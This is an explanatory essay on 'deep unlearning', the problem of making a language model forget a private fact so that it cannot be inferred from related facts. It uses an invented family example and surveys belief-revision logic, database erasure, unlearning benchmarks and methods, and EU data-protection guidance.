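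What users can infer also depends on what they already know. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022) shows that someone who doesn't know how database entries are connected learns only the range of possible values for a hidden entry, while someone who does know can narrow it down. Developers can't list what every user knows, but they may not have to. Chakraborty and colleagues propose limiting how far the remaining data changes a questioner's belief, whatever it was at the start. Forgetting would then not count as failed just because a user was already 90% sure about Wyatt. Yet the size of the change still depends on the user. The fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father gives the answer to someone who attended Camila's wedding, but means little to someone who has never heard of her marriage. Limiting the change for every possible user would mean removing any fact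 that could be decisive for somebody.

A similar problem arises over time, because a guarantee that holds on the day of deletion can fail when new records strengthen a weak connection or a new model gets better at predicting the missing value. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore want systems to maintain erasure, with checks that detect when new data has undermined an earlier guarantee. A permanent list is unrealistic under these conditions, but a dated list with a plan for reviewing it can still be realistic.

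### How to give up a belief

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what is now called the AGM theory of belief change. One part of it concerns contraction, which means giving up a belief without adopting another in its place. The theory represents a person's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows from it, and writes K ÷ p for what remains after the person gives up p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), which had a major revision in July 2026, lists six basic requirements, including these:

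- Closure: the remaining beliefs include everything that follows from them.
- Success: the remaining beliefs do not imply p, unless p is a logical truth.
- Inclusion: contraction adds no new beliefs.
- Recovery: adding p back restores all the original beliefs, or K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

Success is the same requirement as in deep unlearning. Recovery is meant to keep the change minimal, since a person who gave up too much would not get everything back by readopting p. It is also the most disputed requirement. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later confirms that she had a child. Recovery implies that the reader should again believe she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for them was the novel.

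Recovery is undesirable for unlearning because it requires K ÷ p to keep "if p, then q" for every original belief q. A model that had given up both the target and Camila's marriage would have to retain "if Wyatt is Camila's child, then Camila is married to Xavier." A user who suspected the target was true could use this conditional to infer the marriage.

Closed sets of beliefs also provide an extreme version of the claim that everything supports the target. Anyone who believes p is committed to "if q, then p" for every q, including "if Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, then Wyatt is Camila's child." Together with the belief that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, this implies the target. Every belief in the set is therefore a premise in a two-step derivation of the target, and giving up the target means giving up at least one premise of every such derivation.

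A more sensible response than giving up Shakespeare is to work with a belief base, which contains only beliefs that a person holds independently of the others. The odd conditional about *Hamlet* is not in the base, because the target was the only reason to accept it, so it disappears when the target does. Recovery no longer holds in general and is replaced by a different safeguard, which lets contraction remove a belief only if that belief helps to imply the one being given up. Using a belief base answers the logical version of the objection, but not the version about weak evidence, since Wyatt's neighbourhood is a fact in its own right.

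### Which belief has to go?

Kernel contraction, a method associated with the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, works on belief bases. A kernel is a minimal set of beliefs that implies the unwanted belief. To give up the unwanted belief, a person must remove at least one belief from every kernel. Wu and colleagues hold the rules fixed, and their minimal deep unlearning sets contain at least one fact from every kernel and no unnecessary facts.

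Take a base with three beliefs: p, "if p, then q", and q. Suppose the person wants to give up q. One kernel is q by itself, and the other consists of p and the conditional. There are three ways to cut both.

| Beliefs removed | What remains |
|---|---|
| q and p | "If p, then q" |
| q and "if p, then q" | p |
| All three | Nothing |

Removing all three beliefs is more than necessary. Each of the other options removes two and keeps one, and restoring either removed belief would bring q back, but logic gives no reason to prefer one option to the other. Nayak, Chen and Lin therefore hold in *Forgetting and Update* that discarding a belief requires a method of choosing from outside logic.

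AGM theorists often choose by ranking beliefs according to their value for inquiry. A law of nature explains more than a single observation does, so a person should normally keep the law. Developers have a different reason to keep rules. If p stands for the facts about Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father, the conditional is the rule that connects those facts to the target. A developer could perhaps train a model to stop applying this rule, but users would still know it. The developer is left to choose between removing the fact about the marriage and removing the fact about Wyatt's father, and no general principle determines which.

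The result of a contraction also depends on which beliefs are basic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first and his basic belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Two models that give the same answers before unlearning could likewise need different facts removed, depending on which facts each learned directly and which it infers, and a list of their answers would not reveal this difference.

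There are also computational limits. *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (2024) proves that the problem of uncomputable contraction arises in every "non-finitary" logic, meaning roughly one that can express infinitely many things. Restricting the beliefs a system may hold does not remove the problem, though the paper develops computable methods for one such logic. A finite list of triples with simple rules avoids the problem but leaves out whatever such a list can't express.

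### Can a system forget without choosing?

Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter proposed a definition of forgetting in 1994 that avoids the choice altogether. As Eiter and Kern-Isberner explain, the idea is to make a body of knowledge neutral about one fact, p, while preserving what it implies about everything else. If φ is all the knowledge joined into one statement, then

forget(φ, p) = (φ with p replaced by "true") or (φ with p replaced by "false").

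Suppose φ is "John is a student, or Joe is a student, or John is a teacher." Replacing "John is a student" with "true" makes φ true whether or not the other two parts are true, so forgetting that fact leaves no information. If φ is "everyone is a student", forgetting whether John is a student leaves "everyone other than John is a student", and John may or may not be one.

In the invented family, φ contains the target, the two supporting facts and the rule that a husband's child is his wife's child. Replacing the target with "true" leaves the supporting facts, and the rule then adds nothing about Camila and Wyatt. Replacing it with "false" produces a contradiction, so only the first alternative remains. The result contains the marriage, the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father, and the rule with an exception for Camila and Wyatt.

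The result is unique, and forgetting several facts gives an equivalent result in any order. But it protects Camila only from someone who accepts the exception, because any user who knows the ordinary rule can still deduce the target from the two facts. The definition doesn't require choosing between supporting facts because it treats the inference as internal to the system, whereas deep unlearning is concerned with inferences by outsiders.

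A later definition, for forgetting a person entirely, replaces the person's name with "someone", so that "Camila Flores is married to Xavier Ross" becomes "someone is married to Xavier Ross." This preserves everything that doesn't mention Camila by name, but anyone who knows about the wedding can still identify her.

### What can a database guarantee?

Databases are an easier case than language models because their administrators can record every entry and when it arrived. *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) uses such records to define a standard for deletion. After an entry is deleted, nobody should be able to use a given list of dependencies to infer more about it than they could have before it was added.

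Suppose a database has Alice's area code, 949, and later adds that she lives in Irvine, where area codes are either 714 or 949. If an administrator deletes the area code, the city still narrows the area code down to two possibilities. That inference was impossible before the area code was added, so the administrator has to delete the city too. But if the database had the city first, the inference was already possible and the city can stay. The retraining standard is more lenient, since a model retrained without the area code would keep the city in both cases.

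The researchers tested this standard by deleting random entries from five datasets with 3 to 11 rules each. The table shows how many additional entries they had to delete for each random one. The last column gives the result for a method that also looks for a minimal set but can't account for what the database contained when the entry was added.

| Dataset | Using the order of entries | Ignoring the order |
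|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 0.29 | 321.1 |
| Tax records (synthetic) | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Campus sensors | 5.43 | 1,021.8 |
| Conference papers | 3.78 | 74.5 |
| Customers and suppliers | 17.63 | 722.2 |

The low numbers in the middle column depend on leaving older entries alone, even when those entries reveal the deleted value. Someone who wants a secret kept would not care which entry came first, so the last column is a better guide to how much else deep unlearning might have to remove. Language models also keep no record of when they learned each fact.

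Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the dependencies on the list. They consider this compatible with data protection rules that require reasonable and cost-effective measures. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) describes a similar limit. It requires deletion to have essentially the same effect as if the company had never received the data, but notes that some user actions create connections the company cannot track. For example, a friend might read Camila's post and repeat its contents elsewhere in different words.

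Extra deletions can reveal information. In the salary example from the 2026 database paper, a company deletes one employee's pay band, but everyone else at the same level is in band B4. Suppose the company also deletes the employee's team and job title, which predict pay only from band B3 upward. An observer who notices the gaps can guess that the employee was in band B3 or higher. Chakraborty and colleagues found no existing system that controls this kind of leak. A language model that discussed everyone's marriage except Camila's would give a similar hint.

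### Do all the wordings have to be listed?

A model can learn to withhold a fact in forms that its training did not include, so differences in names, wordings and languages are less of an obstacle than they seem. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues note that the facts to forget are few, though people can ask about them in countless ways, while the knowledge to keep is everything else, which nobody can list. They argue that the retain set therefore defines the effective forget set, because what a model loses depends on which neighbouring facts it is trained to keep.

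Their dataset, SUITE, covers four topics, including the *Challenger* disaster and Steve Jobs's medical history, with 25 facts to forget for each. Training uses direct questions, such as how many seconds after liftoff *Challenger* broke apart, and reverse questions, such as which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. The test adds indirect questions that never name the topic, such as one about "the disaster of January 1986". A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of any question reveals it.

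The knowledge to keep falls into 16 levels of closeness to the forgotten facts, from other facts about the shuttle to distant subjects. Further questions share only their form with a forgotten question (how long Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres) or only a single word (the depth of the Challenger Deep).

The researchers first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a narrower dataset, which had only direct questions about the facts to forget and no questions about the shuttle's other history. They then repeated the experiment with SUITE. The table shows the percentage of *Challenger* facts that the model still revealed in answer to at least one question, and its accuracy on the knowledge it should keep.

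| Method | Revealed, narrow training | Revealed, SUITE training | Kept, narrow training | Kept, SUITE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| GA with training on the retain set | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

With narrow training, direct questions revealed only 16% of the facts after NPO and 4% after RMU, so testing with direct questions alone would have missed most of the leaks. All the methods also damaged knowledge of the shuttle's other history, reducing accuracy on it from 44% to 16% or less. Better training data helped every method except RMU. This supports the claim that the choice of facts to keep matters as much as the algorithm.

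JensUn++, the researchers' own method, trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten facts, even when part of the answer is already written, and to keep its original word probabilities on everything in the retain set. After the model had unlearned all four topics in turn, questions revealed 3% of the facts, down from 95%, while accuracy on the knowledge to keep fell from 53.2% to 51.6%. Adding questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other tricks absent from training raised the share of revealed facts by at most two percentage points for any method. This suggests that developers needn't write out every form of a fact, though it is weaker evidence about less widely used languages such as Turkish or Amharic.

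The results are less informative about deduction, because "the disaster of January 1986" is another description of the same event, not a separate fact that implies the target. SUITE doesn't test whether someone could reconstruct a forgotten fact from the facts the model was trained to keep. Peleg and colleagues are probably right that the retain set determines where forgetting stops, but someone still has to decide whether Camila's marriage belongs in it.

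### Is a limited specification enough?

Nobody needs a complete list if a limited one prevents the inferences that matter. A developer can fix the rules, the number of steps, the level of confidence, the kind of questioner and the acceptable cost, then promise protection within those limits. Chakraborty and colleagues express a promise of this kind as

total leakage ≤ leakage through listed rules + leakage through unlisted rules.

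The developer controls the first term on the right and must either estimate the second or report it as a remaining risk. This is a good reason to think that deep unlearning can be meaningful without a complete list of what to forget. But each limit leaves something out, and people other than the developer are often better placed to set it.

| Limit | What it leaves out | Who could set it |
|---|---|---|
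| Fixed rules | Inferences that nobody thought of | Subject specialists and the person who made the request |
| Maximum number of steps | Longer deductions | Independent testers |
| Confidence threshold | Guesses just below the threshold | A regulator or court |
| Named questioner | People who know more than that questioner | The person who made the request |
| Maximum cost | Facts with too many connections to protect | Someone who represents other users |

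The developer who writes the deduction rules should not be the only one to test the result. If the same 48 rules determine which facts to remove and which deductions to check, the model can pass every check even though the target fact can still be deduced with a rule that isn't among the 48.

Limiting the number of steps makes sense only when each step is uncertain. If every step in a chain is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step conclusion is right about 59% of the time, and a confidence threshold would already exclude many such chains. If the rules have no exceptions, the fifth step is as reliable as the first, and a user can ask about each one separately. The number of steps also depends on how the facts are recorded, since one database may use a single fact where another uses two.

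A confidence threshold has to apply to the retained facts together, because each of the ten clues about Wyatt would pass on its own. The threshold also requires confidence scores that match how often inferences are right, and someone has to decide whether a 30% chance of guessing a child's identity is acceptable.

Specifying who might ask may be the most useful limit, because which supporting fact to remove depends on what that person already knows. But probably only Camila knows whether the man she is worried about attended her wedding, so she would have to tell the company more about her private life to get the right protection. Protection designed around that man could also fail against a journalist who knows who Wyatt's father is but not whom he married.

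The limit on how much knowledge can be removed may conflict with all the others. There may be no set of facts whose removal keeps the target below the confidence threshold without exceeding that limit, especially if the person is famous. The developer then has to accept a higher risk, remove more true facts or block certain answers without removing the knowledge behind them. Camila has little reason to mind if strangers lose access to facts about Xavier, and the developer has a commercial reason to remove as little as possible. The strangers and Xavier would normally have no say in what is removed.

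## Can methods remove supporting facts without too much damage?

A developer who wants to stop people from deducing a fact can make the model refuse questions that depend on it, make the model forget much more about the people involved, or make it forget a few well-chosen supporting facts. Refusal does the least damage because it removes nothing. The other two options remove supporting facts, but the methods tested so far also damage knowledge the developer didn't intend to remove.

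### Refusing questions that depend on the fact

Choi and colleagues, whose chained questions showed how little standard unlearning affected multi-hop answers, also proposed a remedy called MUNCH. It works on top of an unlearned model and needs no further training:

1. GPT-4o splits a multi-hop question into single-hop parts, such as "Who is the head of government of the City of Sydney?" and "What is the occupation of that person?"
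2. The original model, from before unlearning, answers each part in turn.
3. The unlearned model calculates how probable it finds each of those answers. A very improbable answer is probably one that the developer had the model forget.
4. If the uncertainty about any part exceeds a threshold, the system replies with something like "I don't know". Otherwise it gives the answer to the last part.

Choi and colleagues added MUNCH to a Llama model that had unlearned facts with NPO and retain training. On multi-hop questions that depend on a forgotten fact, the correct answer ranked first 90.0% of the time before MUNCH was added and 7.4% after. On multi-hop questions that don't depend on one, the rate fell from 95.4% to 86.2%, because the system also refused some questions it should have answered. For Phi, the rate on these questions fell further, from 90.2% to 76.8%.

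MUNCH first compares each part of the question with a stored list of the facts to forget, and measures uncertainty only if it finds no close match. The scores combine both checks, so the good results may not be due to uncertainty alone.

MUNCH also keeps using the original model with the knowledge still in it, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. That may be acceptable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it offers no protection once someone else has the weights. The stored list also contains everything people wanted forgotten.

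For deep unlearning, the more serious gap is that MUNCH checks only for facts the developer has listed, so it can block questions that use the target fact but not questions that reach the same answer through unlisted facts. MUNCH splits "Who is the child of Camila Flores's husband?" into a question about Camila's marriage and one about Xavier's child. If the forget set contains only the target fact, neither part matches a listed fact, and the system may answer "Wyatt Ross".

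### Forget sets written by the model itself

Widening the forget set is harder than it sounds because the person making the request cannot see what the model knows. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a request doesn't match a model's knowledge. For each of 20 invented authors from TOFU, they taught Llama2-7B ten facts and held back five. In the first experiment, the request covered five of the learned facts. In the second, it also covered the five held-back facts. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer before and after gradient ascent (GA).

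| Facts | Before | After a request for known facts | After a request that added unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the narrower request left out some facts about an author, the model lost those facts only slightly more than it lost facts about other people. Forgetting did not spread through an author's biography, which gives little reason to expect it to spread to supporting facts. Adding facts the model had never learned barely improved forgetting and made the general damage much worse.

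A formula helps to explain this. One step of GA on a forget set F changes the loss on another set of facts, D, by about

η · ⟨g_F, g_D⟩,

where η is the step size, g_F and g_D are the gradients for the two sets, and the brackets denote their inner product. The more the gradients point the same way, the more a forgetting step damages D. Kim and colleagues found that gradients from never-learned facts overlapped much more with those from retained facts than gradients from known facts did. A developer who pads a forget set with supporting facts from an encyclopedia could therefore do a lot of damage while removing very little.

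The model itself can supply the list of facts to forget. Kim and colleagues ask it about a person five times, turn the replies into triples, ask follow-up questions (a book title leads to its year of publication), and drop facts that the model contradicts when asked again. In the resulting forget sets, 54% of the facts were not among those the model had learned from TOFU, compared with 91% when they simply asked the model for questions and answers. GA lowered the average probability of correct answers from 0.990 to 0.372 for the forgotten authors and from 0.989 to 0.621 for the others.

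In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) aim to remove everything a model knows about a person. In each round, they ask the model for triples about that person, then train it to make those triples, and descriptions it wrote at the start, less likely. They tested this on Mistral-7B with 30 real people, using only facts the model originally got right. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the person's attributes to zero with either the self-generated text or Wikipedia text, but accuracy on other people's attributes was 84.0% with the self-generated text and 12.4% with the Wikipedia text.

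Removal did less damage when the list of facts was more complete. The triples covered only 38% of the facts the model knew about each person. When Yamashita and colleagues also named the relations to ask about, such as place of birth, coverage rose to 88% and accuracy on other people's attributes rose to 89.1%. Perhaps the model needed less additional training to lose facts the list had missed.

Removing every fact about a person also blocks chains of deduction, although Yamashita and colleagues tested only facts one link away. Any chain from Camila to Wyatt must start with a fact that mentions Camila, and none would remain. This would suit Camila if she wanted to disappear from the model, but if she only wanted to hide her child, she might not want to lose every mention of her career as well.

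*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAGE, a system that needs only a person's name, so nobody has to upload private details to have them removed. MAGE repeatedly queries the model about the person, keeps the names that recur, queries the model about those too, and generates a forget set from the resulting graph. It also generates questions about neighbouring people that the model should still answer. On RWKU, the celebrity benchmark, MAGE with NPO reduced the score for knowledge of the target from 0.678 to 0.330, but the score for neighbouring knowledge also fell, from 0.690 to 0.404. With RWKU's own forget set, the scores were 0.640 and 0.651, so the model kept its neighbouring knowledge mainly because it had forgotten so little.

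### Keeping the neighbours

Two other methods leave the forget set as it is and try to limit what else changes. NEDS, by Dahal and colleagues, applies NPO to the target while training the model to keep the ten neighbouring facts closest to it in meaning. It minimises

forgetting loss on the target + λ · (weighted training loss on the neighbours),

where λ sets how much the neighbours matter. This is nearly the opposite of removing supporting facts. If Camila's marriage is among the ten neighbours, NEDS strengthens one of the premises that reveal her child.

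Dahal and colleagues tested NEDS on their benchmark, GONE, which has 1,614 questions that a model should fail after unlearning and 252 that it should still answer. The questions it should fail include direct, reworded, inverse, two-hop and three-hop forms, but methods train only on the direct ones. A forgetting score of 1 means that none of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's reply. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

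| Method | Direct | Inverse | Multi-hop | Distant facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Prompt telling the model to refuse | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.950 | 0.273 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

NEDS's excellent results here are hard to reconcile with others in the same paper. In a robustness test on the same model, NEDS had a forgetting score of only 0.062 on direct questions, about the same as with no unlearning. In another, the model still assigned the correct answers to direct questions an average probability of 0.786 after unlearning, down from 0.943 before.

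The last column is also weak evidence about nearby knowledge. Each fact to be kept has an object more than three links away from the forgotten one, which deliberately excludes supporting facts that could be used to infer the target. RWKU does test neighbouring knowledge, and accuracy on those questions fell from 90.7% to 57.7% with NEDS but only to 86.7% with NPO. NEDS made the model forget more of the target, but the RWKU experiment didn't use neighbouring facts as anchors, so it doesn't show how well such anchors work.

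KLUE, by Yang and colleagues, restricts which parts of the network can change. For each neuron, it multiplies the activity by the effect that a small change in that activity would have on the correct answer's probability, and takes the largest value across the words of the question. A high score suggests that the neuron helps to produce the answer. KLUE then tries to exclude neurons that favour the answer whatever the question, and updates only the remaining high-scoring neurons. Yang and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed existing methods on their benchmark. But KLUE starts from the target fact alone, so it cannot identify a separate fact about a marriage that supports the target.

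### Choosing which supporting facts to cut

DUMIC, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, searches for a small set of supporting facts whose removal blocks every known route to the target. Like *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, it uses a graph with a confidence score for each fact. It works in three stages.

DUMIC searches for candidate paths, which are chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object. It prompts the model for facts related to the subject and collects the names in the replies. It adds names decoded from the model's middle layers, since the model may associate a person with the subject without mentioning them. For each name, it prompts the model for the relation that connects the name to the subject, then repeats the process from that name.

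To verify candidate paths, DUMIC first uses a language model to check whether the facts on each path together support the target, without outside knowledge. It then turns each fact into a multiple-choice question with an "Unknown" option and keeps only the facts whose questions the original model answers correctly and confidently. In a run with 200 targets on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, 4,067 of 10,971 candidate paths remained.

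DUMIC combines the surviving paths into one graph and weights each fact by the model's confidence in it. It then finds a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal leaves no path from subject to object. It adds these facts to the forget set alongside the target and unlearns them all with a standard method such as GA or NPO.

A minimum cut is much easier to compute than the smallest minimal deep unlearning set, because every deduction has to be a route through the graph. DUMIC therefore misses deductions that don't form a route. Joining verified paths can also create unverified routes, which the cut has to block too.

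### A cut worked by hand

Suppose Camila also has a daughter, Iris, and the model holds five supporting facts with these confidence scores:

| Supporting fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| Xavier is Camila's husband | 0.9 |
| Xavier is Wyatt's father | 0.6 |
| Iris is Camila's daughter | 0.7 |
| Iris is Wyatt's full sister | 0.8 |
| Xavier is Iris's father | 0.5 |

Two short paths lead from Camila to Wyatt, one through Xavier and one through Iris. Removing the lowest-weight fact from each (Wyatt's father at 0.6 and Iris's link to Camila at 0.7, for a total of 1.3) still leaves a longer path. Camila's husband, Xavier, is Iris's father, and Iris is Wyatt's full sister, so Xavier must be Wyatt's father too.

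| Facts removed | Total weight | Does it block every path? |
|---|---|---|
| Wyatt's father, Iris's link to Camila | 1.3 | No |
| Wyatt's father, Iris's link to Wyatt | 1.4 | Yes |
| Camila's marriage, Iris's link to Camila | 1.6 | Yes |
| All five | 3.5 | Yes |

The minimum cut has a total weight of 1.4 and separates Wyatt from both his father and his sister. The model keeps the facts about Camila's marriage and her daughter, and the fact that Xavier is Iris's father.

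### How much forgetting does the cut buy?

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on facts from the Harry Potter books. They built a reference graph from 4,122 extracted facts. From the facts each model knew, they chose the 100 with the most supporting paths.

 The main score measures path disruption, meaning how far unlearning weakens the supporting paths in the reference graph, whether or not DUMIC's search found them. A second score gives the share of neighbouring facts, up to three links away, on which the model's answer did not change. These are the results for NPO with training on a retain set:

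| Model | Facts removed | Path disruption | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and the cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and the cut | 0.883 | 0.891 |

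On Gemma, a model from Google, removing every supporting fact disrupted almost all the paths but changed four in five neighbouring answers. The cut avoided most of that damage but also lost most of the extra forgetting. On Qwen, the results came much closer to combining the extra forgetting with low damage.

Path coverage may explain part of the difference, since a cut can't be expected to block paths that the search never found. The search found at least one verified path for over 90% of targets on both models, but one path is not enough if a target has 20. In total, it kept 1,376 paths on Gemma, compared with 2,794 from a search of the reference graph, and 2,618 on Qwen, compared with 3,197.

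Some of the improvement comes from more training. The cut increased Qwen's forget set from 100 examples to 236. When Wang and colleagues ran target-only unlearning on 236 examples too, its path disruption rose from 0.555 to 0.716, about half of the gain they got with the cut. The choice of facts accounts for the rest. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen supporting facts would show whether the minimum cut matters or whether any supporting facts would work as well.

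The results were much weaker with LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. Target-only unlearning with NPO and retain training scored −0.377 on Qwen, meaning the model became more confident about the supporting paths overall. The cut raised this to −0.051, which Wang and colleagues report as an 86% improvement, though the score was still below zero. GA's score rose more, from 0.109 to 0.789, but the method considerably damaged reasoning.

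DUMIC also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, path disruption fell from 0.991 with 50 targets to 0.915 with 100 and 0.729 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have covered the additional targets less well. 200 facts is a small number for a company that receives deletion requests from the public.

### What the path score leaves out

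The path disruption score covers only supporting facts, although Wang and colleagues' definition of deep unlearning also requires low confidence in the target itself. A model could score 1 and still name the target when asked directly.

A path counts as fully disrupted if the model answers "Unknown" or chooses a wrong option for any fact on it. Otherwise, the path's score is

(confidence before − confidence after) ÷ confidence before,

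where a path's confidence is that of its weakest fact. If that confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the path scores 0.37, even though the model still answers every question on it correctly and a user could still make the deduction.

Averaging over paths can also hide incomplete forgetting. If unlearning fully disrupts nine of a target's ten paths and leaves the last unchanged, the target scores 0.9, even though a user needs only one path to recover the fact. The share of targets with no usable path left would be more useful to someone protecting a secret.

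A broken model can also score very well on path disruption. After GA on all the supporting facts, Gemma scored a perfect 1.000, but none of its neighbouring answers stayed the same and it scored zero on a reasoning test.

Low confidence may also be temporary. *Erase or Hide?* (2026) found that widely used unlearning methods create neurons that hide knowledge, much of which can return with later training. If the facts in a cut are only hidden, an unrelated update to the model could reopen the paths.

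### Is confidence a fair price for a fact?

DUMIC weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, so losing the facts with the highest confidence counts as the most damaging. This is somewhat reasonable, because models often assign the highest confidence to facts that appear in many documents, and removing a fact that users can easily find elsewhere does little to protect anyone.

But the same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. A fact that appears in many documents is easy to look up after a model forgets it, while an obscure one may be hard to find elsewhere. Confidence also doesn't show how many people need a fact, how many other answers depend on it, or whether anyone objects to its removal.

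A developer could set the weights differently without changing the algorithm. In the worked example, suppose the model must keep the fact of who Wyatt's father is, so the developer gives it a weight of 100. The cut with the lowest total weight, 1.6, now removes Camila's marriage and her link to Iris. The model keeps the facts about Wyatt's father and sister but loses those about Camila's husband and daughter. Both cuts hide the target, so the choice of weights determines whose family facts the model keeps.

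Removing supporting facts may harm people who never requested it. If the model forgets who Wyatt's father is, it may no longer connect Xavier with his son, or it may name another man as the father. Neither the score for neighbouring answers nor the accuracy measure that Wu and colleagues use counts such losses, and for Gemma the cut added 132 facts to the 100 targets.

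## Do privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge need different standards?

Making a model forget who Xavier Ross's son is also removes a fact about Xavier, and whether that is fair to him depends on why someone wanted it removed. A mother protecting her child's privacy, a publisher whose novel a chatbot recites, and a government worried about weapons need different knowledge removed. The law also treats these cases differently, although most of it was written before people worried about what a language model could deduce.

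### What can a person have erased?

Article 17 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) lets people demand that a company erase personal data "concerning" them on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. Article 17 contains nothing about other facts from which someone could deduce the erased data.

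For a model trained on web pages, the most relevant ground for erasure is probably objection. Private developers often justify such training by their "legitimate interest", which does not require consent but gives people a right to object. If someone objects, the developer must erase the data unless it has overriding grounds to keep it. Camila Flores's request would involve weighing her interests against those of the developer and perhaps the public. Deep unlearning includes no such weighing, because its only criterion is whether a supporting fact helps to imply the target.

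All this assumes that a trained model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, decided in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that this depends on the model. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out of it is insignificant. The test covers both direct extraction and ordinary questions, and allows for any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Personal data can include inaccurate information that a model has inferred statistically, which suggests that the invented murders in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint could qualify.

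The opinion describes output filters and later training meant to "remove or suppress" personal data as extra safeguards that can help a developer justify using the data. It does not set a test for how thorough the forgetting must be.

The regulators went a little further in July 2026 with the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which was open for consultation until 30 October. They acknowledge that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. If a model reveals sensitive data that the developer collected unintentionally, such as someone's health or sexual orientation, they want the developer to block it immediately, for instance with an output filter, and to consider unlearning in the longer term. They also warn that a model could infer more about a person by combining data about them with data about other people,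 but none of the measures they list involves looking for the facts that make such an inference possible. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, complains more broadly that the EDPB admits the technical limits but does not always adjust its requirements to match.

### When does an inference count as personal data?

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another draft from July, covers deduction in the most detail. In one example, a company publishes the total salary of its engineers, €550,000. Internal reports show that it has six engineers and that five of them form a product team whose salaries total €480,000. Anyone with both the published total and the reports can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000, though neither source gives an individual salary.

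An inference like this makes the data fail the EDPB's test for anonymity if the inference is "specific and meaningful". It is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be able to affect that person's rights and interests, and it must depend on the data in question, not just on general knowledge. For example, guessing that Connor probably likes green because green is a popular colour reveals nothing from Connor's own records.

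When nobody can trace how an inference works, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the data, one with the person's records and one without them. If the inference works only with the first version, it depends on those records.

The EDPB's comparison resembles one with a retrained model, but it removes more data. A model retrained without the blog post about Camila's child would still learn about her marriage from the wedding notice. The EDPB's comparison would also leave out the notice and everything else that relates to Camila, so the deduction would fail. By that test, the deduction depends on Camila's data, even though the retraining standard allows it. However, the EDPB designed the comparison to determine whether data is anonymous, not what a company must erase on request.

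The guidelines also set some of the limits that a workable forget request needs. The chance of identifying someone has to be insignificant, but it doesn't have to be zero. A company should consider the cost and time involved, the available technology and what else people could find out. Those people can include neighbours, former partners and investigative journalists. The EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, and recommends reassessing the risk periodically. It doesn't specify what probability counts as insignificant.

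Aliases are an easier case, because a description can identify a person without naming them. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit who is walking a dog" may identify one individual. "Xavier Ross's wife" can identify Camila in the same way, so a model that withheld information about her child only when a question used her name would still hold personal data about her. Many logical consequences of a forgotten fact are personal data too. "Camila Flores is a parent" is information about her whether or not it helps anyone to identify Wyatt, so she could also ask for its removal.

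### Whose data is a fact about a relative?

The EDPB explains that information can relate to a person by its content, its purpose or its effect. Information about someone else relates to Camila by its effect if using it could harm her rights or interests and there is a concrete possibility that someone will treat her differently because of it. The fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father does not mention Camila, but if a stalker could use it to find her child, there is a good argument that it is her data as well as Xavier's and Wyatt's.

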